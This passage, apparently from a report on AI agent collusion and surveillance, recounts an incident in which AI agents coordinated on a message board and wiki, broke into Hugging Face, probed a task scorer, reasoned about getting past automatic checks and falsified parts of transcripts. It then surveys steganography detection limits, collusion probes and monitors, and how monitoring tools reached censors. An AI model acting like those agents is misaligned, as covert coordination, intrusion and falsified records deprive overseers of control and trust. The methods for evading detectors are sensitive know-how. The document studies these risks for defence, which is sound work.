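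OpenAI was slower to discuss the wiki. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had regarded the edits as misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) and as similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. On 16 September it published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of other unexpected or concerning behaviour.

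Most of what outsiders know about the message board depends on OpenAI's cooperation. Greenblatt and the METR staff had six days at OpenAI's offices and studied little more than a week of activity. They say they know of no important redactions beyond those they mark in their report. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate. Still, much of the report is unflattering to OpenAI.

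### Unwatched and undetectable channels

An operator could read an unwatched channel but doesn't, whereas he can read every word of an undetectable channel without knowing that it carries a message. Both of OpenAI's problems involved unwatched channels. The notes on the board were mostly in abbreviated English, and the investigators could open about three-quarters of the 5,855 files they identified there. Most of the others were damaged or incomplete. A steganography detector would not have helped, because the agents had not disguised these messages as anything else.

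OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but it didn't run that software on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

Reading everything also takes a lot of work. The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were fragments of files. They also received transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each. They used about $400,000 in computing credits and had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were running the same model, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also found that agents had falsified small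 parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsified parts they found were obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed more convincing ones.

Public accounts sometimes make the agents sound more secretive than the evidence suggests. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. But the passage he cites from the METR and Redwood report describes the experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to learn about the scorer. The investigators found that agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. The wiki messages, which Greenblatt and the METR staff did not study, seem to contain more talk of hiding.

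Being readable probably helped the board grow. An agent that came across it could understand the notes at once and reply. If the first agents had hidden their messages with a shared key, newcomers would have seen nothing of interest.

OpenAI's agents used a package store that the company needed for its own work and a website that belonged to somebody else, much as Collage and other tools for dissidents were designed to use public sites. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the wiki messages, told Reuters that they resembled "the operation of some sort of underground network". In some of them, the agents discussed using Tor. Unlike a dissident, who has to disguise her messages because she expects the state to read the site, the agents got by without a disguise because no one at OpenAI was paying attention for weeks.

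Like Simmons's prisoners, who insisted on a code proving who had written each letter, some agents began to add digital signatures to their messages on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages between them. The signatures proved who had written a message but hid nothing. Their adoption suggests that agents with an open place to talk can agree on a cryptographic convention within days.

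Investigators found two readable channels, but there may also have been hidden ones they couldn't detect. The transcripts offer a partial check. The agents wrote freely about cheating and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so they would probably have mentioned hiding messages in innocent text if they had been doing it. This check will be less reliable for models whose reasoning reveals less.

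### What agents do without being told

Most laboratory research has studied undetectable channels. When Motwani and colleagues gave their warning in 2024, models could not yet collude reliably, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* still described them that way at the end of 2025. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Rippin, Marshall and Africa conclude that agents with suitable tools can now build strong hidden channels, and that the main remaining obstacle is that agents acting independently must settle on the same scheme.

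Most such tests instruct the model to hide a message. They are useful for showing what a model can do, but they don't show that it would hide a message unasked.

The OpenAI incidents are better evidence on that question, because nobody told those agents to contact each other. But the conditions were unusual. OpenAI believes the habit began when it trained agents to work together on shared tasks, and then spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible, and the company had reduced its usual safeguards for the test. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest drop. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agents would behave this way.

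Agents can also coordinate against people's interests without hiding anything. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated market in which models from every major developer were told to maximise profit and given an optional chat channel. They repeatedly formed cartels without being told to collude. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle." A regulator could have detected the collusion by reading the chat.

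Other cases are harder to spot. The 2026 survey of threats to AI agents describes experiments in which every message was true and harmless on its own, but the sequence helped the agents coordinate. Such a conversation contains no hidden message for a steganography detector to find, and a human reader might not object to any single line.

Some of the disagreement is over the word "collusion". *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people readily applied the word to OpenAI's message board even though the agents rarely tried to evade humans. People don't usually say that friends who secretly plan a surprise party are colluding. For an operator, it matters more whether the agents had permission to work together and what they did. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was serious no matter how openly the agents discussed it.

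The sceptical case is strongest for agents that nobody is watching, since they have no need to disguise what they write. It may weaken as companies follow OpenAI in monitoring more of their agents' work. Closer monitoring might lead agents to stop contacting each other or, as Motwani and colleagues warned, lead some to hide their messages better. The incidents of 2026 can't show which is more likely, because the monitors that might have caught these agents were not running.

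## What detection can find, and who is placed to do it

The monitors that might have caught OpenAI's agents would have been reading undisguised messages. Hidden messages are harder to detect. If a warden sees only the text, there is a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do. He can do better if he also knows how the writer produced the text or what the reader did with it. An AI agent's operator can usually find out both, but a state reading its citizens' posts usually can't.

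### The limit on reading text

A warden can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be his false-alarm rate, the share of innocent texts that he flags, and β his miss rate, the share of stegotexts that he lets through. However he reaches his verdicts, he ends up sorting texts into two piles. An innocent text lands in the flagged pile with probability α, and a stegotext with probability 1 − β. Cachin applied his measure of divergence to the two piles:

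*d*(α, β) = α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β]

The quantity *d*(α, β) is the average evidence, in bits, that a verdict provides when the text has no hidden message. The warden bases his verdict on the text alone, so it can't provide more evidence than the text does. If the divergence between cover text and stegotext is at most ε, so is *d*(α, β).

For a perfectly secure scheme, ε is 0, so innocent texts and stegotexts are equally likely to be flagged, and α = 1 − β. A warden who flags 30 per cent of innocent texts will also flag 30 per cent of stegotexts, which is no better than picking texts at random without reading them. The proof holds whatever the warden's skill, computing power or motives, so it applies to safety engineers as well as secret police.

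When ε is small but not 0, the warden has a slight chance of detecting a hidden message. If he allows no false alarms, α is 0 and the formula gives β ≥ 2^(−ε). The crude scheme described earlier, in which 0 meant word A and 1 meant word B, had a divergence of about 0.029 bits per word. Over ten such words, the warden must miss at least 82 per cent of hidden messages. Over a hundred words the minimum falls to 13 per cent, and over a thousand it is practically zero. A slightly flawed method may therefore be safe for one short note but unsafe for a long correspondence.

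Real senders usually stretch a short key, so their protection holds only against wardens with realistic computing power. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that this weaker guarantee can be achieved, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also depends on their existence.

### Searching through millions of messages

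Many hidden messages are easier to detect than this, because the sender used an older method or made a mistake. Searching a whole platform is still hard, because hidden messages are rare. Suppose a warden screens 10 million messages, of which 100 contain something hidden. His detector catches 99 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
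| Something hidden | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Nothing hidden | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. For half of them to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Reading the flagged messages won't show which ones contain a hidden message, since they all look ordinary and the warden doesn't have the key.

The same detector is much more useful where hidden messages are more common. If one message in a hundred contained a hidden message, half of the alarms would be real. An operator who already suspects a particular group of agents may face a rate that high, but a state screening a city's restaurant reviews does not.

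Published test scores can hide this problem. Yan and colleagues note that the usual measures, such as accuracy, suit tests in which about half of the texts contain a message. The detector in the table would score 99 per cent on such a test.

Another weakness of the tests is that a detector could do well by learning to recognise machine writing instead of hidden messages. The cover text is usually a set of human-written sentences, and the stegotext is a model's continuation of their opening words. On a platform where many people write with chatbots, such a detector would flag them all. Of the 60 detection methods in the survey, 46 were tried on a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 on film reviews from 2011. Yan and colleagues list only five detection methods that can use large language models.

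### The search of eBay

In February 2001, USA Today reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on the internet. Other outlets repeated the claim, some of them naming eBay, but none of the reports gave evidence that a reader could check. To test the claim, Provos and Honeyman downloaded two million pictures from eBay auctions and found no hidden messages, as they report in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (2001).

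Their detector looked for traces of three programs that hid data in JPEG pictures. A JPEG file stores a picture as a long list of numbers, and these programs replaced the last binary digit of some of them with encrypted bits. In an ordinary picture, one of two neighbouring values, such as 2 and 3, is usually more common than the other. Encrypted bits look random, so they turn some 2s into 3s and some 3s into 2s, which evens out the two counts. The detector flagged pictures in which the counts of such pairs were unusually close. The researchers could then try to confirm that a flagged picture held hidden data by guessing the password from a dictionary.

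The detector missed about 2 per cent of test pictures made with the first program, 15 to 60 per cent of those made with the second, and about 60 per cent of those made with the third. It could not detect pictures made with a newer version of the third program, OutGuess 0.2, which left the counts unchanged. A good password would also have defeated the confirmation step. The search is therefore good evidence that eBay was not full of pictures made with the older programs, but it couldn't rule out a few careful users.

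Provos and Honeyman had found no false alarms when they tested the detector on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera. But LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* reports that the detector flagged about 20,000 of a million pictures in a follow-up search of USENET, an old system of discussion groups. If all of those were false alarms, which the eBay result makes plausible, the false-alarm rate was 2 per cent.

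### Watching what agents do with a message

AI agents leave more evidence than pictures do, because they act on what they read. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) proposes a detector for agents that belong to different companies. Its example is a purchasing platform where rival suppliers' agents submit bids. Some of the agents secretly agree who will win each round, which takes only one to three bits of hidden information. The platform can't look inside the suppliers' models, so the detector uses the agents' messages, timing and use of software.

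The detector combines five signals. The main one is whether an agent's messages predict outcomes, such as the winner of a round, more often than they should. The second comes from shuffling the agents' identities to check whether it matters who said what. The others are unusual word statistics, the timing of messages and patterns in the agents' use of tools. The operator sets the alarm threshold using sessions without collusion, so that at most 1 per cent (or 0.1 per cent) of them raise an alarm. Ghanem would then test the detector against agents that keep changing their code to avoid detection.

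Ghanem also derives that the detection rate can't exceed α + √(ε/2), where α is the false alarm rate and ε is the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 1 per cent false alarms and a divergence of 0.005 nats, no detector of this kind can catch more than 6 per cent of cases. Cachin's stricter formula lowers that limit to about 2.3 per cent.

Sending more hidden information generally forces agents further from normal behaviour. Ghanem concludes that there is a threshold rate, in bits per round, below which detection is no better than chance. He writes that giving agents tools lowers this threshold, but by his own definition tools should raise it, since agents with more places to hide information can send more undetected. If the agents share a key and control their own random draws, the threshold could be several bits per word, because the methods described earlier hide that much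 without any divergence from normal behaviour.

The detector remains unproven, because the tables in Ghanem's paper contain what he calls illustrative placeholders, which he plans to replace once he has run the experiments. He also expects difficulty with agents that spread a message over several sessions, because a detector that starts afresh each session never collects enough evidence.

In October, *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reported results from a different kind of test. If a message contains a code, its exact wording should affect only the agent that knows the code. Denamganaï therefore rewords the message in the suspected partner's recorded input, without changing its meaning, and reruns the agent to see whether it acts differently. He then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model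 that has the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.

Suppose the partner keeps its price in nine out of ten reruns with the original message and in three out of ten with the reworded one, a change of 0.6. If the outsider keeps its price in five out of ten reruns with either message, its change is 0, and the gap between the two changes is 0.6. Since models don't give the same answer every time, Denamganaï subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce.

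He tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In some runs, two of the sellers had a code. A message beginning with S meant that the partner should keep its price, and one beginning with L meant that it should lower the price. The messages were harmless remarks about the market. The gap was 0.59 when the agents used only the code, and about 0.5 when the sender also announced a price openly, whether or not the announcement agreed with the code. Without a code, the gap was between −0.10 and −0.01, even when the two sellers shared their profits or stated their intentions openly.

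A language model that read only the sender's messages flagged none of the 50 markets for collusion. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody had been told to collude, but only six of the ten with just the code. The false alarms may have been partly justified, because the uninstructed sellers talked openly about minimum prices.

The test worked on a simple code that Denamganaï had given the agents himself, in one market and with one model. In principle it should also work on messages hidden by the methods described earlier, which depend on the exact wording, provided the partner acts on them soon enough for the change to show. It can't detect a code carried by the sender's choice of topic, because rewording doesn't change the topic. Denamganaï also assumes that the agents don't know about the test.

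### Looking inside the model

An operator with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Researchers commonly report its quality as an AUROC score, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen guilty case above a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

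Some published probes for collusion score close to 1. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that this was largely because every colluder in the tests had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman set up committees of three to eight agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. Some agents followed a secret instruction to push the worse option, and others were given the same instruction but refused. A published type of probe scored 0.46 and could not tell the colluders from the refusers.

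Mohsin and Rahman's best probe separated them perfectly, but its score dropped to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input. An operator can read the agent's input, so he doesn't need a probe to find an instruction there.

A probe trained on agents that had made their own choice picked up some information about the decision, scoring 0.73 with the instruction removed. Used as a monitor before the vote, with 1 per cent false alarms, it caught 45 per cent of attempts. The better of two language models that read the public discussion caught 25 per cent. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so the discussion gave a reader little evidence. Probes did much better on agents that had been trained to collude and had no instruction, scoring 0.995.

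### What an operator can record and repeat

An operator of AI agents faces the same limit on what reading text can reveal, but doesn't have to rely on the text. The operator owns the agents and the computers they run on, and so can keep records and run experiments that would be impossible with people.

| Possible measure | Operator of AI agents | State reading citizens' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Record what the writer read beforehand | Yes | Only on devices it controls |
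| Record the random draws behind the text | Yes, if he runs the model | Only on devices it controls |
| Record what the reader does next | Yes, for his own agents | Partly, by watching people |
| Rerun the case with one detail changed | Yes | No |
| Reword messages | Yes, at some cost in quality | On platforms it controls, but users would notice |
| Close the channel | Yes | Yes, but everyone else loses it too |

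The record of random draws matters most for detecting the methods described earlier, which use message bits to choose words. If the operator's software makes and records the draws, the operator can rerun the model with the same input and draws and should get the same text. If the agent had substituted its own bits, the two texts would differ. Exact reruns are hard because different hardware can produce slightly different probabilities. Even an exact rerun can't rule out a message carried by the agent's choice of subject.

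A state has no such record of how Alice wrote her paragraph about dumplings, though it could get some of the missing records by controlling people's devices. Even then, it couldn't replay her morning with one detail changed, or replace Bob with a fresh copy to see whether he still goes to the station. The police can follow Bob, but only after something has made them suspect him.

An operator can also act as an active warden by rewording every message. Denamganaï cites experiments in which rewording cut the capacity of the tested schemes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Without rewording, range coding would hide about 800 bits per kilobyte at the rate it reached with Llama-2. In other experiments he cites, methods designed to survive rewording still got a single bit through more than 90 per cent of the time. Motwani and colleagues proved that rewording can't remove information carried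 by meaning. For example, if recommending the fish means yes and recommending the soup means no, a faithful rewording preserves the answer.

Hopper and colleagues proved that some hidden messages can, in theory, survive a warden who alters them, provided his changes stay within the limits set by their model. An operator of AI agents can make larger changes or close the channel. Agents have no right to communicate privately with each other, so the operator mainly has to consider how much useful work would be lost.

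### Open models and agents with different owners

Whoever runs the model has the operator's advantage, and that may not be the company that made it. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can no longer record the copies' inputs and outputs. A gang that runs such a model could keep every record in the table, but it has no reason to look for hidden messages that it wants its agents to send. Until investigators seize the gang's computers, they have only the text and whatever else they can observe. Alice also depends on outsiders lacking these records when she runs an open model on her own laptop.

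Agents that belong to different companies create a similar problem without criminal intent. In Ghanem's bidding example, each supplier can examine its own agent, but the platform has only the bids and messages. Denamganaï's test would need the partner's recorded input, which a supplier suspected of rigging bids might not want to hand over.

Even a monitor with full access to the agents' internal states works less well when the agents use different models. In a simulated auction described in *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), such a monitor had an average AUROC of 0.993 when all the agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. Companies on a shared platform would probably use a mixture of models, and nobody would have full access to all of them.

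The companies could agree to share limited records with an auditor, and Ghanem suggests something similar. This resembles the arms-control solution, in which the parties kept no data secret from each other. A platform can require such an agreement for entry and can also require a fixed form for bids, which leaves less room for hidden information. A company that refuses can take its agents elsewhere.

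### When one bit is enough

A further objection applies even to an operator with full records. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that sharply limiting how much a hidden channel can carry may not reduce the harm it can do. He starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program, which sends a bill for its work to the program's owner. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson advised closing such a channel if possible, and otherwise reducing how much it can carry.

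That works well if the program leaks arbitrary fragments of the data, but an AI agent can work out which fact would do the most damage and send only that. One bit is enough to reveal, for example, whether someone has a particular illness or is likely to default on a loan. If the choice of question is obvious to both the sender and the receiver, they don't have to discuss it.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that limiting the channel still helps in some cases. It protects the customer if the sender doesn't choose what to leak, if the two sides have no shared idea of which fact matters, or if the channel carries less information than the fact contains. The last condition is easy to meet when the harm would come from leaking a whole database, but much harder to meet for a single yes-or-no fact. If the answer is yes for one person in a hundred, it contains only about 0.08 bits on average. If rewording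 still leaves 3 bits per kilobyte, one kilobyte of text is enough to identify one of eight suppliers.

Schroeder de Witt also doubts some of the operator's other measures. An overseer can pose as a fellow conspirator to see whether an agent will answer in code, but this stops working once agents can check who sent a message. OpenAI's agents had begun signing their messages within days. According to earlier work he cites, even simple rewording of messages makes agents significantly less useful. He expects better models to help the agents more than the overseers, because better monitoring mostly narrows a channel that may already be wide enough for collusion.

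This argument is about the worst case and doesn't establish how often agents would behave this way. They would need a reason to collude and a shared idea of what to send. But it means that a low rate of hidden communication is poor evidence of safety when a single fact is dangerous, and that a state rewording everything its citizens write could still miss a "yes" or "no" between two people who had agreed on the question.

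Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that undetectable communication can't cause unacceptable harm. An operator can do this by limiting what agents know and what they may do. If a person must approve every large payment, an agent that receives a secret signal to make one can't do so alone. Such approval doesn't help when an agent leaks a diagnosis, because the harm is done as soon as the wrong person learns it. It is safer to keep an agent that handles medical records from communicating with outsiders at all, even if this makes it less useful.

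## How earlier monitoring tools reached censors

Companies have good reasons to build tools that read AI agents' messages, but a government could later use the same tools on its citizens. This has happened with earlier monitoring tools. Web filters made for schools became part of national censorship systems, and Iran bought the kind of wiretapping equipment that democracies require in their own telephone networks. Showing that a tool reached a censor is usually much easier than showing that the censor would have been less effective without it.

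### Web filters made for schools

In the 1990s, parents, schools and employers began to buy software that blocked pornography and other unwanted websites. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig warned in 1997 that such tools had "vertical portability", meaning that a government could install for a whole country what a parent installed on one computer. By 2011 this had happened in at least nine countries, according to *West Censoring East* (Noman and York, 2011), a report for the OpenNet Initiative, an academic project that tested internet filtering around the world. Internet providers in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Tunisia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen had used American or Canadian filters to block political and social websites. The report's figure of over 20 million affected users is the World Bank's estimate of everyone online in the nine countries, not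 a count of people who tried to open a blocked page.

The products needed hardly any changes. Their makers sorted websites into categories and sent customers regular updates. One product, SmartFilter, listed more than 25 million sites in over 90 categories. A school might block the categories for pornography and gambling, while a national provider could also block the one for tools that get around filters. Providers could also add their own addresses, and they mostly added local opposition sites, because the commercial lists covered Arabic less thoroughly than English.

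The makers' mistakes also caused sites to be blocked nationwide. SmartFilter classified Twitter as a dating site, so Twitter became unreachable in some countries that blocked dating sites, such as the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that governments used the foreign lists to decide some of what they blocked, since a government is unlikely to have made the same odd mistake independently.

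Netsweeper, a Canadian company, advertised that its filter could enforce government rules based on "social, religious or political ideals". Websense, an American company, had a policy against government censorship and said in 2009 that it had stopped sending updates to Yemen. But in August 2010, Yemen's main internet provider blocked the OpenNet Initiative's own website as a "Proxy Anonymizer", an error that also appeared in Websense's database. About ten days after the researchers confirmed the block, Websense reclassified the site as an educational institution, and it soon became reachable from Yemen. Noman and York infer that Yemen was probably still receiving the updates.

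There is very strong evidence that governments used school and office filters for censorship, but less reason to think they censored because the filters existed. Iran used SmartFilter without a licence, and internet providers in Syria blocked opposition sites with Squid, a free program designed to make web pages load faster.

### Sandvine in Pakistan

Sandvine, a Canadian company, made deep packet inspection equipment that helped internet providers manage their traffic, for example by stopping file-sharing from slowing everyone else's connection. Equipment that can recognise file-sharing can also recognise forbidden websites and block them.

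In 2012, Pakistan wanted a national system for blocking web addresses. Sandvine was one of five companies that said they would not bid, and campaigners praised it for that, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*. But in 2013, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Netsweeper's filtering product on the network of the country's largest internet provider.

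Sandvine's refusal did not last either. The private equity firm Francisco Partners bought the company in 2017 and merged it with a competitor. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces Sandvine shipments to Pakistani companies starting in 2017 and reports that the first version of the country's Web Monitoring System, installed in 2018, used Sandvine's technology. The new ownership may explain the change of policy, but the dates alone can't prove it. The authorities had also hoped the system would search the web for keywords and block "immoral" pages automatically. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a presentation to internet engineers, says that part did not work because the technology was not ready.

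Sandvine supplied other governments besides Pakistan's, including those of Egypt, Belarus and Russia, according to Access Now's *Proceed with caution*. In February 2024, the United States put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. That September, Sandvine acknowledged past misuse of its products and called its own response insufficient. The company has since renamed itself AppLogic Networks, and the statement is now on its website under that name. The United States removed Sandvine from the list in October 2024. By then it had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024).

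The pressure clearly changed Sandvine, but it is less clear that it helped the people whose internet was censored. The company had promised to leave Egypt by the end of 2025. In February 2026, eleven human rights groups and news organisations wrote to Sandvine that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites. In their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), they ask whether Sandvine equipment left in the country is still doing the blocking. In Pakistan, a Chinese supplier took over from Sandvine in 2023 and at first reused some of its hardware. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* attributes Sandvine's departure to the pressure of American sanctions, although the company was not formally listed until 2024.

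### The Geedge leak

The new supplier was Geedge Networks, founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of China's national firewall. In September 2025, journalists and human rights groups published investigations based on more than 100,000 of its internal documents, and activists then released the whole leak. InterSecLab, a research group that studied the documents, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify.

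Kazakhstan was Geedge's first foreign customer. Ethiopia followed around 2021, after war broke out in its Tigray region, and Myanmar in 2023, two years after a military coup. According to Global Voices, Geedge helped Myanmar's military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp.

Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits inside telephone and internet companies' networks and can inspect or block nearly all of a country's traffic. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes a control program that lets a customer's staff choose which VPNs to block without understanding the underlying technology. Geedge also combines the addresses of circumvention servers found in all its customers' countries, so if censors in Ethiopia discover a server, Pakistan can block it almost immediately. Customers also receive features that Geedge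 has already tried out in China.

In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues extracted 6.9 million working web domains from the leak and tested them from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked domains that were missing from both of the lists most used in censorship research. In Pakistan alone, 113,796 of the leaked domains were blocked. But a domain's presence in the leak doesn't mean that Geedge told anyone to block it. Block lists were rare in the files, and many of the domains seem to have come from monitoring customers' traffic. Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that Myanmar had used the equipment to target particular activists, although the equipment can do this.

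There is strong evidence that these exports happened, but Geedge's products were for censorship from the start, so they are poor evidence that tools made for innocent purposes are later used for censorship. They do show that a censor no longer needs its own large engineering force, and that a system bought from Geedge can still include Western technology. Pakistan's second filter reused equipment from the American firm Niagara Networks that had been bought for the first. Geedge also used licensing software from the French company Thales to control how long customers could run its products. Thales replied that the software had nothing to do with surveillance and that Geedge's products didn't need it to function.

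### Wiretaps built into telephone networks

Companies sold filters to censors, but wiretapping functions spread partly because democracies made them compulsory. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a suspect's calls. European countries adopted similar rules, and standards bodies wrote technical specifications for lawful interception. Since a few manufacturers supply phone companies all over the world, the function became a routine part of their equipment.

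In 2008, Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, supplied Iran's state-controlled telephone company with a monitoring centre, the system from which officials select and listen to calls. The sale attracted little notice until June 2009, when Iranians protested against a disputed presidential election and the government arrested thousands of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the equipment could inspect internet traffic. Nokia Siemens denied this, saying the equipment covered only telephone calls. Barry French, one of its executives, told the European Parliament in 2010 that the company should have understood the situation in Iran better beforehand. He also pointed out that Iran, like most countries, legally required phone networks to have an interception function.

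In both versions, a European company sold the equipment. It is harder to say whether European and American law caused the sale. The rules had created an industry that made such products, and the seller could cite them as a respectable explanation. But Iran would have wanted to tap its citizens' phones anyway, and a monitoring centre is a separate product that Nokia Siemens could have declined to sell.

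In 2009 the company sold its monitoring business, which became Trovicor and later Datafusion, now based in the United Arab Emirates. Amnesty International lists Datafusion as the seller of the interception system that Pakistan requires in every phone and internet company. The system uses software from the German firm Utimaco and can follow more than four million people at once, about 2 per cent of the population. An official who enters a phone number can see the person's location, calls and text messages, and the names of the encrypted websites they visit. Pakistani law requires a warrant, but court records show no sign that anyone ever obtained one for this system, and since 2024 intelligence officers above a certain rank haven't needed one.

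Phone companies in Europe and Pakistan may use much the same wiretapping equipment. A judge has to approve each tap in the European country, but nobody enforces that requirement in Pakistan, and the manufacturer cannot supply judicial oversight with the equipment.

Intruders can also use a wiretapping function that the law requires. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed one such case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's Greek network used Ericsson switches, and a 2003 software upgrade had added the ability to tap calls. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for ordering taps and logging them. In 2004, unknown intruders installed software that turned on the tapping function for about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, and sent copies of the calls to prepaid mobiles. With no log of taps to check, nobody noticed until text messages began to fail in January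 2005.

A larger case came to light in the United States in 2024. Hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom the American government links to China, had broken into several of the country's largest telephone companies. In November, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen call records, listened to a small number of people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. China could have learned from the wiretap information which of its agents the Americans were watching. China denied involvement.

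In Greece, the intruders' software depended directly on the lawful wiretap function. The link is weaker in the American case, where the hackers got in mainly through weaknesses in ordinary network equipment and would have found a great deal to steal even without the wiretap systems. After the intrusion, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, which the FBI had complained about for a decade.

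### Apple's photo scanner

A monitoring tool's purpose can widen even if nobody exports it, because its owner can give it something new to look for. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would reduce each photo to a numerical fingerprint and compare it with fingerprints supplied by child protection organisations. Apple would be able to examine an account only after about 30 matches, and it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

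More than 90 civil liberties groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. They were less concerned about the search for abuse images than about what Apple might be made to search for next. A phone cannot determine what the fingerprints represent, so a government could demand that Apple add, for example, the picture of Tank Man. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would use only fingerprints supplied independently by organisations in at least two countries. Critics answered that a company that sells phones in China cannot promise to disobey Chinese law. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued later in 2021 that searching on people's own devices amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every phone.

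Apple postponed the scanner within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", which was much the same reason its critics had given. The case is evidence that Apple took the danger seriously, but because the scanner never ran, it doesn't show what governments would have demanded.

In 2004, the British internet provider BT introduced a system known as Cleanfeed to block web pages that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had identified as containing child abuse images. In 2011, film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge agreed, partly because BT already had the technology, so the cost would be modest. This is unusually direct evidence that the first use made the second easier. However, the extension happened in public,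 under an existing copyright law, and concerned piracy rather than politics.

### Private messages in the European Union

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order online services to search private messages for child abuse material. The proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and receiver can read. To search these, software on the phone would have to check each message before encrypting it, as Apple had planned to do with photos. The European Parliament rejected this part, and the member states did too after years of negotiation, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site Netzpolitik.

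In November 2025, EU member states adopted a position that no longer obliged companies to scan all private messages. Opponents quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) argued that it would still push companies to do so "voluntarily" by rewarding those that did. In June 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content.

The remaining dispute is over messages that companies can already read. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, summarises it as a choice between letting services scan all users voluntarily and making them scan suspects. At least nine governments want services to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. Parliament's negotiators would allow only searches for known images, aimed at particular users and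 approved by a judge. A sixth round of talks at the end of September settled some other points but not this one (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

Both sides campaigned in early December. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, publicised a letter in which nearly 600 scientists asked the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning. According to O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government, which is chairing the talks between member states, that children's safety was at risk unless the states reached agreement "without delay". The negotiators planned to meet again on 8 December.

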